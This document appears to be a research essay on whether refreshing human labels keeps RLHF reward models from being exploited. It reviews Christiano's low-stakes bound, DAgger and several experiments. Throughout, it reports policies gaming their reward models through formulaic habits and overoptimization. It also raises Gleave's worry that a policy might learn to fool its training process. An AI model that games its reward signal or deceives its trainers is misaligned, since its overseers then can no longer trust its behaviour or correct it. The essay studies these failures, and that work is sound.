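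Gleave's main concern at first was that an exploit could do harm that outlasts its correction. He thought of training as a path through possible programs. If the reward model rewards bad behavior for a while, the policy may acquire a component that works against its developers, and later corrections may teach that component to fool the training process instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no reason why a policy that had briefly learned some exploits should generalize very differently from one that hadn't. He also expected such failures to be harmless and to appear early, because a model doesn't have to be clever to find them. He thought companies would therefore want to fix them. When the two resumed the discussion under the post about Go programs, Gleave said either view could turn out to be right.

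He had also suggested a way to avoid reinforcing exploits. Developers would train the policy against the current reward model, label the results, refit the reward model, and then retrain the policy from its last saved version. They would move on only when labelers approved of the outcome. Gleave expected this to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and thought the number of extra labels would be a good measure of how serious the exploits were.

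### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Greenblatt said he was assuming low stakes throughout. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, had defined the term in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain is important.

Suppose an AI system receives inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and produces outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and makes aligned decisions, the ones its developers would want, at every later step. Two quantities describe the situation:

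- The *stakes bound* $r$ is the most that $U_t(y)$ can differ between two possible outputs at any one step. (This $r$ is a constant, unlike the reward model's score $r(x, y)$.)
- The *latency* $k$ is the delay before new data can influence behavior. Developers can train on everything up to step $t$ before the system makes its decision at step $t + k$.

The goal is to lose no more than a constant multiple of

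$$r\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

in total utility, compared with a system that makes aligned decisions throughout.

To see where this comes from, take $k = 1$ and write $y^*_t$ for the aligned decision at step $t$. Since $U_t$ assumes aligned behavior at every later step, the utility after the actual decision at one step equals the utility of making the aligned decision at the next: $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$. Neighboring terms therefore cancel in the sum, and the total loss is

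$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

Each term is the loss from a single decision. In online learning, where a system learns from a stream of cases while acting on them, such a sum is called *regret*. If the loss functions are convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minima to get stuck in), ordinary gradient descent keeps the regret below a constant times $r\sqrt{T}$. Roughly, the excess loss on the $t$-th decision shrinks like $r/\sqrt{t}$, and these losses add up to about $2r\sqrt{T}$.

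This removes the worry about distribution shift because the regret bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, and so holds even if an adversary picks them. For a reward model fitted once, the possible damage grows with $C(\pi)$, which measures how much likelier the policy's outputs have become. The regret bound contains no such factor. When a new kind of input arrives, the system makes mistakes, each mistake adds at most $r$ to the regret, and retraining reduces them. The bound already includes all the regret added during this relearning.

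With $r = 1$, $k = 100$ and a constant of 1, the bound for $T = 10{,}000$ decisions is $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$. This rules nothing out, because each decision can lose at most 1. For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the bound is $100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$, a tenth of the largest possible loss. The average loss per decision is at most $rk/\sqrt{T}$, so the bound restricts the loss only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$. If a policy writes 100,000 outputs between labeling rounds, $T$ must exceed 10 billion outputs.

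However, Christiano's bound grows more with latency than it has to. Nobody would train a language model this way, but suppose $k$ separate learners take turns, so that each one receives its feedback before its next decision. Each makes $T/k$ decisions and loses about $r\sqrt{T/k}$, so together they lose about $r\sqrt{kT}$. With the same numbers, the total loss is 1,000 for ten thousand decisions and 10,000 for a million, or 10% and 1% of the largest possible loss.

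### What the low-stakes argument assumes

Developers can't compute $U_t$ exactly, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano initially assumes that they can, then lowers the target to doing as well as an aligned system in expectation. He doesn't claim that RLHF reaches even this target. He proposed the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he warns that the case can still be dangerous. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of them decisive. Applied to RLHF, the argument covers the reward model's errors in predicting labels but not errors in the labels themselves.

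One commenter on the post objected that the difficulty of generalizing had only moved. The trained system can adjust safely to each new domain, so it never has to generalize far, but the training signal must then be right in every new domain. The objection is sound, and in RLHF it applies to both the policy, which is trained on the reward model's scores, and the reward model, which is trained on human labels. Fresh labels mean the reward model doesn't have to generalize as far, but labelers must then judge kinds of work that nobody has judged before. Christiano regards generalizing from questions people can evaluate to ones they can't as a core part of finding a good objective, so his argument doesn't assume that it is easy.

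The $\sqrt{T}$ rate also depends on the loss being convex, and a neural network's loss is not. Christiano instead compares the system with the best model that gradient descent can find. He argues that if training misses the optimum, it does so for aligned and unaligned models alike, and that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why the aligned model isn't much harder to find. He called the argument heuristic and said that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it. Another commenter replied that the alternative to deploying the system might be human workers rather than a different learned model. If people can do better than any model gradient descent finds, the comparison is too lenient.

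The theorem applies directly if developers retrain only the reward model's final layer, because the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ is convex in that layer's weights. Suppose the best weights lie within a distance of 10 from the starting weights, and the feature vectors of two compared outputs are never more than 1 apart. Gradient descent then has a regret of at most $10\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons. After 10,000 comparisons, its average loss is at most 0.1 higher than that of the best fixed final layer in hindsight. For comparison, a model that always gives both outputs the same score has an average loss of 0.69.

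Mistakes must also be recoverable. The bound is useful only if $rk$, the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano lists what this rules out, including systems that quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Text that a chatbot writes during training mostly meets the condition because nobody acts on it, but an agent that sends messages or changes files may not. A training method might itself raise the stakes. Christiano answered a related worry in the comments by saying that the assumption describes the problem in the world, so it does not excuse a method that creates high stakes internally. Greenblatt noted that a reward model that was always right could handle high stakes by filtering outputs before they take effect, but his own argument gives up on such a reward model at the outset.

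### A precedent in imitation learning

A policy that learns to copy an expert has a similar problem with changing data, because its own actions determine which situations it faces next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyze a policy that has learned only from the expert's demonstrations. Suppose it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters. Over a task of $H$ steps, each with a loss of at most 1, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one error may lead to unfamiliar situations where the policy keeps making errors. They cite an example in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. By their formula, an error rate of one in a thousand on correct inputs leads to about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps, compared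 with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Their solution is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger. The expert first performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the demonstrations. Then the policy performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Developers add these labels to all the earlier ones, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that does best on a validation test. In early rounds, the expert can take over some of the time so that a clumsy policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

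After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$\text{cost} \leq \text{expert's cost} + u\,H\,\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u = 5$, $H = 100$ and an error of 0.001, the main term is 0.5, compared with 10 for learning from demonstrations alone. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the advantage disappears. This is Christiano's requirement of recoverable mistakes in another form.

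Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy trained to copy a human driver's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from farther away and so never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger added those situations to the training data.

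The guarantee leaves out much of what RLHF needs. It assumes that the expert gives the right answer in every situation the policy reaches, even strange ones. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that this is hard even in physical control tasks, where constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate and disrupts the expert's corrections. *ASkDAgger* (2025) adds that the method needs a teacher's continuous attention and lets an unsafe policy act while it learns. The guarantee also measures success against the expert, so it doesn't help developers who want a policy that outperforms its teachers. And $\varepsilon_N$ may be large if no single policy can fit all the situations collected.

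Most importantly, the argument omits that DAgger gives a policy no incentive to seek out errors. DAgger trains the policy to match the expert's answers, whereas RLHF rewards it for finding outputs that the reward model overrates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the trained system's incentive to exploit its helper models as low in imitation learning and high in reinforcement learning on a learned reward model.

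Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to RLHF. They fit a model of how a system such as a helicopter responds to its controls, and then compute the policy that looks best according to the model. The costs are known and the responses are learned, while in RLHF the reward is the learned part, but optimization has a similar effect in both. Where data are scarce the model may underestimate costs, and the policy is drawn to exactly those places. If developers collect data only once, then apart from the optimizer's own error, the policy's shortfall relative to any other policy $\pi'$ is at most a multiple of

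$$\frac{c(\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error on the collected data. The factor $c(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often that state-action pair appears in the data. For the three summaries after strong training, the corresponding ratio is 457, which comes from the padded summary.

Ross and Bagnell then collect new data in every round, half from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, and refit the model to all the data collected so far. Their guarantee no longer contains $c(\pi)$. The argument for fresh data therefore still holds when the policy optimizes against a learned model, provided that some model in the class fits all the data well. But the guarantee still contains $c(\pi')$, so the exploration data must cover what a good policy would do. Samples from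 the current policy don't reliably provide that coverage, for the same reason that they seldom reveal underrated outputs.

Later theory has reduced DAgger's advantage within imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that copying demonstrations with a logarithmic loss avoids the $H^2$ growth for a deterministic expert, if the class of policies contains the expert and the same policy acts at every step. Without further assumptions about the class, labels on the learner's own behavior cannot improve on this in general. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that a version of DAgger needs no more data than copying, even when mistakes are not recoverable. These results count less against fresh labels in RLHF, because demonstrations show the learner the behavior it should reach, while comparisons between a starting policy's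 outputs may contain almost nothing like the outputs of the better policy developers want.

### What "any policy" can mean

The premises support the claim that, for any given policy whose outputs people can judge, a flexible enough reward model trained on enough labels of those outputs will be accurate about them on average. This is close to trivial, since with unlimited labels people could score every output directly and do without a reward model. The premises do not support the stronger claim that one reward model can be right about every policy, and Greenblatt never makes that claim.

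Greenblatt needs something between the two. As training passes through a series of policies, each refitted reward model must guide the next stretch of training well enough, using a practical number of labels. Online learning theory supports this. In the calculation for a retrained final layer, the figure of 10,000 comparisons does not depend on how capable the policy is, and the bound would hold even if the policy chose its outputs to cause as much error as possible.

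However, the bound applies only to the average over the whole run, so a reward model can satisfy it and still fail badly in some rounds. The bound also compares the reward model only with the best final layer. A more capable policy may find bad outputs that the reward model's fixed features cannot distinguish from good ones, and then even the best final layer scores them wrongly. Developers would have to retrain the features too, which makes the training problem non-convex and may take far more labels. Neither Christiano's bound nor DAgger's limits how fast the number of labels needed grows as policies become more capable.

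## What happened in experiments that renewed the labels

Only experiments can show whether fresh labels keep neural reward models accurate enough in practice. The first, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. The reward model kept learning from new labels throughout training. To test whether timing mattered, the researchers repeated the runs with labels collected only at the start, when the agent had barely begun to learn. Both versions used the same number of labels, 700 for the robots and about 5,500 for the games, and a program that knew the real score supplied them.

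Agents trained with early labels only performed poorly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys. Games are a severe test of early labels because an untrained agent plays almost at random. A language model already writes sensible text before reinforcement learning begins, so labels on its early outputs should stay useful for longer.

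The labels also didn't have to arrive at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues gradually requested fewer labels per step, halving the rate by the time training had run twice as long, so each doubling of training time added about the same number of labels. They estimated the cost of an Atari run at roughly $36 for labels at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes chatbots that Anthropic trained with repeated rounds of labeling. About once a week, the researchers refitted the reward model, trained new policies, and gave them to crowdworkers, whose choices between replies became the next labels. They also compared two 52-billion-parameter policies in a controlled experiment. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly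 between early models' replies. The second policy's reward model learned from the same number, with a third from early models, a third from best-of-n sampling, and a third from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so labels on better policies' replies helped more than extra labels on early models' replies.

The final reward model, fitted to all the data, was still less accurate on the newer replies. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from early models, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the policies trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better replies being harder to tell apart. The policies' gains, as measured with crowdworkers, also did not match the reward model's predictions.

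### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how overoptimization changes from one labeling round to the next. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model as both the labeler and the true reward. Theirs had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the reward models it trained against had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

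In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model chose the better one. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran most variants with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive true reward even at large distances. The gap between the reward model's average score and the true reward narrowed with every round. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant.

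Average scores also hid some of the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the two models, they diverged again at large distances in every round, most rapidly in the first. Each refit extended the range in which the reward model was accurate, but the model was still inaccurate beyond that range.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or drawing a fixed number from all the rounds, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had been trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. Wolf and colleagues didn't test 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy alone, which would have separated the two effects.

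A better test of fresh labels compares the first-round reward model with the fourth-round one fitted only to the newest comparisons. Both used 1,000 labels, and both policies started from the same model. The policy trained on the newer labels avoided the collapse, so labels on a later policy's outputs were more useful than the same number on the original policy's. Gleave expected a policy to return to old exploits if its reward model had seen none of the earlier comparisons, as was the case here. This policy did worse than the one trained with the pooled reward model but showed no such breakdown.

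Averaging the scores or the weights of reward models from different rounds did about as well as using the newest model alone. Reward models with 160 million parameters did better throughout than those with 70 million. The gain was largest for averaging the scores and for using the lowest score, and both methods then did nearly as well as pooling the data.

Restarting each round's policy from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from weights partway between the previous round's starting point and its result produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

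The experiment tested fresh labels under harsher conditions than Greenblatt's proposal would. With $\beta = 0.0001$, a policy 200 nats from its start lost only 0.02 points to the KL penalty, so the penalty barely limited how far the policy moved. The policy also trained for a fixed 6,000 steps between refits, even after the true reward had begun to fall. More frequent labeling and a stronger penalty should both reduce that fall, although they would slow training or require more labels.

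Wolf and colleagues consider a reward model that would stay the same if developers trained a policy against it and then refitted it on that policy's outputs. Such a model would need no further correction. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated refits converge to one if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slightly different score can lead to a very different policy. Repeated refits might still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

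### When expert judgments are scarce

Ye and Benton tested larger policies on tasks without checkable answers. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for a first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored it from 0 to 100. In both experiments, they built the reward model from the same model as the policy.

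Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to establish the best achievable result. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They reported the *performance gap recovered*, the share of this improvement achieved by a method that used fewer expert judgments. Training against an unmodified judge with the same instructions as the expert recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans.

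The first kind of refit changed only the judge's prompt. The expert model wrote rubrics, each based on ten graded outputs, to help the weaker judge imitate the expert's grading. Ye and Benton generated several rubrics at once, measured how well the judge's scores under each one tracked the expert's, and trained the policy against the best three together. After every 50 steps, they collected 100 expert grades to check whether the policy was still improving. If its expert score had clearly fallen, they sampled new outputs and generated new rubrics.

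For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgments, roughly a fiftieth of what direct training needed. Almost all of the improvement came before the second set of rubrics. In later rounds, the judge gave nearly everything a high score, and new rubrics generally didn't restore its original agreement with the expert. For plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, slightly less than the judge achieved without them. Replacing the rubrics with graded examples in the judge's prompt mostly failed, although giving each story prompt its own examples also recovered about 35%, with around 5,000 judgments.

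The second kind of refit changed the judge's weights. Ye and Benton fine-tuned the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, first on outputs from the starting policy and then, at fixed intervals, on fresh outputs from the current policy.

| Task | Initial labels | Labels per refit | Training steps between refits | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
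| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The story run with the fewest expert judgments used up to 20 times fewer than direct training. Of the two plan runs, the one with fewer judgments used about 10 times fewer. Ye and Benton attribute the missing 20% mainly to unstable training in later rounds, and think better settings might prevent the instability. Fine-tuning the judge on a small number of initial labels made it agree less with the expert than before, and only thousands of examples reversed this.

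Written critiques appeared to matter more than scores. A version that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. But a reward model trained to predict only the score, with as many labels as the run that used the most, led to overoptimization within 200 steps of every refit. Each refit restored the model's agreement with the expert, but further training destroyed it again.

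This took a very large number of expert labels for what it achieved. Each training step produced 64 stories, so 200 steps produced 12,800, while each refit used 10,000 expert labels. Refitting every 200 steps would therefore take nearly as many labels as having the expert score every story. Refits with fewer labels might have worked, but nobody tried them.

The judge that learned from critiques also wrote one before giving each score, whereas the score-only model had to produce a number immediately. The score-only model may have failed because it couldn't reason about the story first, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra information in the critiques made the difference. Either way, the result matters for ordinary RLHF, whose reward models also output a number without written reasoning.

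In both tasks, the expert was a much stronger model than the policy. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but they could not be systematically wrong because they defined the true reward. The experiments test whether a few good labels can replace many, as when human experts can judge the work but don't have time to judge all of it. They don't test what happens when a policy learns to mislead its evaluator. They also cover only two tasks, with one or two seeds per method.

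### New exploits after a refit

The story-writing run that spread the word "galactic" was the baseline for a method called Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and add penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks each new output against the list, and the policy receives

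$$r(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A penalty leaves the list once no output in the batch triggers it. The method needs no new human labels and never pauses training.

The researchers tested it on stories and on counseling, where the policy writes a counselor's next reply to a client. The counseling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers estimated the true reward using separate benchmarks graded by AI judges. The table gives the best result during training and the result at the last step (step 200).

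| | Counseling (1–6), best | Counseling, final | Stories (0–100), best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak result and also reduced the later decline, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak wouldn't have worked as well. Two other AI judges graded the same counseling conversations and also found a clear advantage. But the largest gain by far was on the part of the counseling benchmark that rates whether replies are natural and not formulaic, which is close to what many of the penalties targeted, and no people judged the outcome.

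Some exploits declined quickly once penalized, others persisted at low rates, and new ones kept appearing. In the counseling run, the language model added 20 penalties, the first at step 5 and the last at step 187. They covered habits such as asking several questions at once, explaining how an exercise works before suggesting it, and offering the client a menu of options.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the counseling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the policy's outputs, each pairing a reply that triggered at least one penalty with a reply that triggered none. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, refitted the reward model and trained a policy against it without penalties. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Most of the exploits that emerged were different from the earlier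 ones.

This result is limited evidence against labeling rounds because the reward model was refit only once and people didn't label the new comparisons. An output also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model to count as the better reply. Any exploit not yet penalized could therefore appear among the preferred replies, and the refit would strengthen it. The result does show that thousands of examples covering a long list of known exploits were not enough to make a reward model safe to optimize.

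Accuracy on held-out comparisons gave no warning. It was 78.48% before the refit and 78.61% after it.

Training on longer conversations didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated client, so that any repetition across replies would appear in the reward model's input. The benchmark score still fell late in training, and some of the same exploits appeared.

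### Seeing an exploit and labeling it

The second premise of the argument for fresh labels is that any exploit the policy uses will turn up in the next samples. These experiments support that premise for exploits common enough to affect the average. By the end of ordinary counseling training, over 90% of replies contained at least one of the listed habits, and about 60% began with "Okay".

Small samples can be enough to find such patterns. The language model in Dynalize reads two outputs for each of 16 prompts and proposes a penalty only if it finds evidence in at least two prompts. If outputs are independent, a habit present in 10% of them has an 84% chance of appearing for at least two prompts in one reading, and a 97% chance of doing so in at least one of two readings. The language model must still recognize the habit as a fault. The benchmarks measure averages, so they wouldn't reveal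 rare exploits that do serious harm.

But an exploit can become too common for comparisons to correct. If every story contains "galactic", a labeler who compares two of them can't express a preference against the word.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a related effect. Training amplified a bias that the preference data favored, until nearly all of the policy's outputs showed it. The researchers then sampled outputs from that policy on 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the rankings to the old data and refitted the reward model. After several rounds, the bias spread less, but the policy's win rate also improved less. Both outputs were biased in most of the new comparisons, so a smaller share of the combined data linked the bias to winning. This weakened the reward model's preference for the bias without necessarily making it penalize the bias.

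Developers can avoid this by pairing the current policy's outputs with those of earlier policies, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Bai and colleagues also kept several versions of their policies in use at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, which narrows the data. Scoring outputs individually is another option, but a labeler who reads one story at a time may see nothing wrong with "galactic", because this kind of repetition is visible only when someone reads many outputs together. When Ye and Benton trained directly on expert scores for too long, the policy's outputs collapsed into a narrow range, even though the expert had scored them all.

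Samples can also give the reward model too little information about good responses. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two replies. Their reward model learned what to avoid, but the data contained little about how to do better than refuse. They proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

### Correcting the reward model in time

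The fourth premise is that the reward model learns from a correction before the exploit does much harm. Refits corrected reward models in these experiments, but whether they did so in time depended on the kind of reward model and how long the policy trained between refits. Ye and Benton's score-only model regained its accuracy at every refit but still failed, because the policy had at least 500 more steps to exploit it. The judge that wrote critiques remained useful over similar intervals.

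Gleave had worried that an exploit might do harm that remains after the exploit is corrected. Wolf and colleagues found a mild form of this in the policies that could not recover, and Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse. The cause seems less sinister than the one Gleave had in mind, a policy that learns to fool its training. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policies' outputs. Reinforcement learning works by favoring some outputs over others, so it can improve a policy little once its outputs are nearly all alike.

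Restarting the policy avoids this damage and takes computing time but no labels. In another story-writing experiment, Ye and Benton trained new policies from the original model against the reward models from three successive rounds. The policy trained against the first reward model, which was fitted only to the original policy's outputs, did not recover the full gap, but those trained against the second and third did. All three reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs near the starting policy, but the later two remained more accurate after several hundred steps. They had also learned from more labels in total, so their advantage isn't due only to where those labels came from. Still, the reward model held most of the gains from the earlier rounds, and a new policy could benefit from them without having gone through the exploits itself.

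Could a refit make matters worse? Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that it can, because the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns. They derive the reward that a policy would maximize if it took this influence into account:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g,\; I(x, y) \rangle$$

Here $I(x, y)$ is the change in the refitted reward model's parameters if the policy produces output $y$ slightly more often, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score fastest. If the refit minimizes squared error, $I(x, y)$ is proportional to $r^*(x, y) - r(x, y)$, which is negative for an overrated output. The second term then usually lowers that output's value, because labeling it will bring down the scores of similar outputs. Ordinary training omits this term,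 so it still pushes the policy toward the overrated output.

Renewing labels can fail even when the labels are perfect. Suppose a reward model can represent only "longer is better" or "shorter is better", while the best answers are of medium length. It learns from labels on short answers to prefer longer ones, and the policy's answers become too long. It then learns the opposite from labels on those long answers, and the policy's answers become too short. If developers refit the reward model only on the newest labels, this cycle can repeat indefinitely. In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues likewise found failure most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward.

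They approximate the missing term with a penalty during policy training. They report that the penalty prevented the failure in simulations and that, with a 1-billion-parameter language model, it produced better responses than ordinary repeated RLHF. Their derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, but this isn't true when developers retrain a whole neural network. The extra term also rewards a policy for raising its own future scores, which may be undeserved if the reward model generalizes badly.

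The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that evaluators and policies trained in turn often come to share the same blind spots. The four-round experiment doesn't fit that claim, because the reward model moved closer to the true reward in each round. But its labels came from a labeler that was right by definition.

It is harder to determine how many labels the corrections need. Asghari and colleagues attribute their tenfold saving in labels partly to a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty and to choosing informative comparisons. But Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which several reward models disagreed, and found that this sometimes hurt performance. Ye and Benton selected outputs on which the judge's scores varied most, or on which the judge disagreed most with the expert, and neither method worked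 better than choosing at random. However, they selected only a handful of examples for a prompt, so careful selection may matter more when choosing thousands of examples to label.

None of these experiments measured how the number of labels needed changes as policies become more capable. The closest comparison is between Ye and Benton's two policies. Haiku 4.5, the more capable one, recovered the full gap with fewer labels than Qwen3-8B, but it also overoptimized more suddenly. The tasks, experts and sizes of the gap all differed, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

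The longest recent series of refits with human labelers comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, trained annotators judged replies in conversations from internal testers and, after the public launch, from users. The researchers refitted 70-billion-parameter reward models on the updated data, then trained the next policy.

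The researchers tested eight of the versions in seven-day randomized trials with users. Seven increased both measures of engagement Meta was trying to improve, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. These results don't depend on the reward model's predictions, and they show that human labels can support useful training over many rounds. But they don't isolate the contribution of fresh labels, because the researchers also changed other parts of the training and had no comparison series with old labels.

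Nie and colleagues also took precautions against exploits. They filtered out comparisons in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, and regularly asked annotators whether a reply followed a repetitive template. They trained each policy against one reward model but also evaluated it with a second. They kept each round of training short enough to avoid overfitting, much as Greenblatt recommends.

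## The argument that stronger policies outrun the labelers

Short rounds of training protect a policy only if new labels arrive in time for the next round. The research plan *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the possibility that they would not. It proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in a reward model, so that users could judge what the agents found and the next reward model could learn from those judgments. Even if this fixed the weaknesses, it might require more data than developers could afford.

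The argument that labelers will fall behind has four premises:

1. Every refitted reward model still has errors that a policy can exploit.
2. A more capable policy reaches those errors in fewer training steps.
3. The supply of human labels grows more slowly than the amount of optimization.
4. Developers will not hold up training to wait for labels.

If all four are true, policies will exploit their reward models "more rapidly than a human is able to provide corrective feedback". *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes this risk.

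### Gleave's version

In his 2023 exchange with Greenblatt, Gleave imagined a company that wants a model to do some task much better than people can. The pretrained model is harmless, but it learned the task from text that people wrote, so it is only about as good as the best of them. Surpassing them takes many more steps of reinforcement learning. Fresh human labels for all of them would be prohibitively expensive, so the company relies on its reward model, and the policy exploits it.

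Greenblatt asked whether the argument assumed that the company collected no labels during training, since companies already collected them to prevent this failure. Gleave said it didn't. He expected companies to collect labels, but not fast enough or in large enough numbers to correct the reward model before the policy exploited it. He added that collecting labels during training is a nuisance and that developers seem to do as little of it as they can.

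Greenblatt also doubted that superhuman performance would take so much reinforcement learning. He argued that predicting people's writing well enough probably requires a model to be smarter than the writers, so bringing out abilities the model already has might be enough.

Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning enormously. In 2023, Gleave's example of a large amount was reinforcement learning with a tenth as many steps as pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model that used more computing after pretraining than during it. Steps and computing are different measures, but Gleave was right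 that developers would want far more reinforcement learning.

However, much of it did not rely on a reward model learned from human preferences. R1-Zero learned from rules that check answers to problems in math, coding and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says rules were chosen because policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training, and because retraining those models takes a lot of computing and complicates training. DeepSeek had therefore seen the failure that Gleave described, and avoided it by using a different kind of reward. The paper does not give the cost of human labels as a reason.

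Gleave's scenario thus applies mainly to tasks without checkable answers. Even for these, he agrees that exploits in ordinary RLHF with repeated labeling are a problem of label efficiency, and that the method will probably work given enough human data and some tuning. But he thinks label efficiency may already be poor. In 2023 he would not have called any existing model aligned, and he expected that almost unlimited good labels would have made GPT-4 and Claude much better aligned.

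He also suspects that RLHF looks more efficient than it is because people mostly see the tasks on which it succeeded. Where it fails, companies will still want a model that does the task, and may train it on a cheaper and less reliable reward. This weakens Greenblatt's argument from the method's commercial popularity, because that popularity is little evidence about the tasks that companies tried and gave up on.

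### Errors that survive every refit

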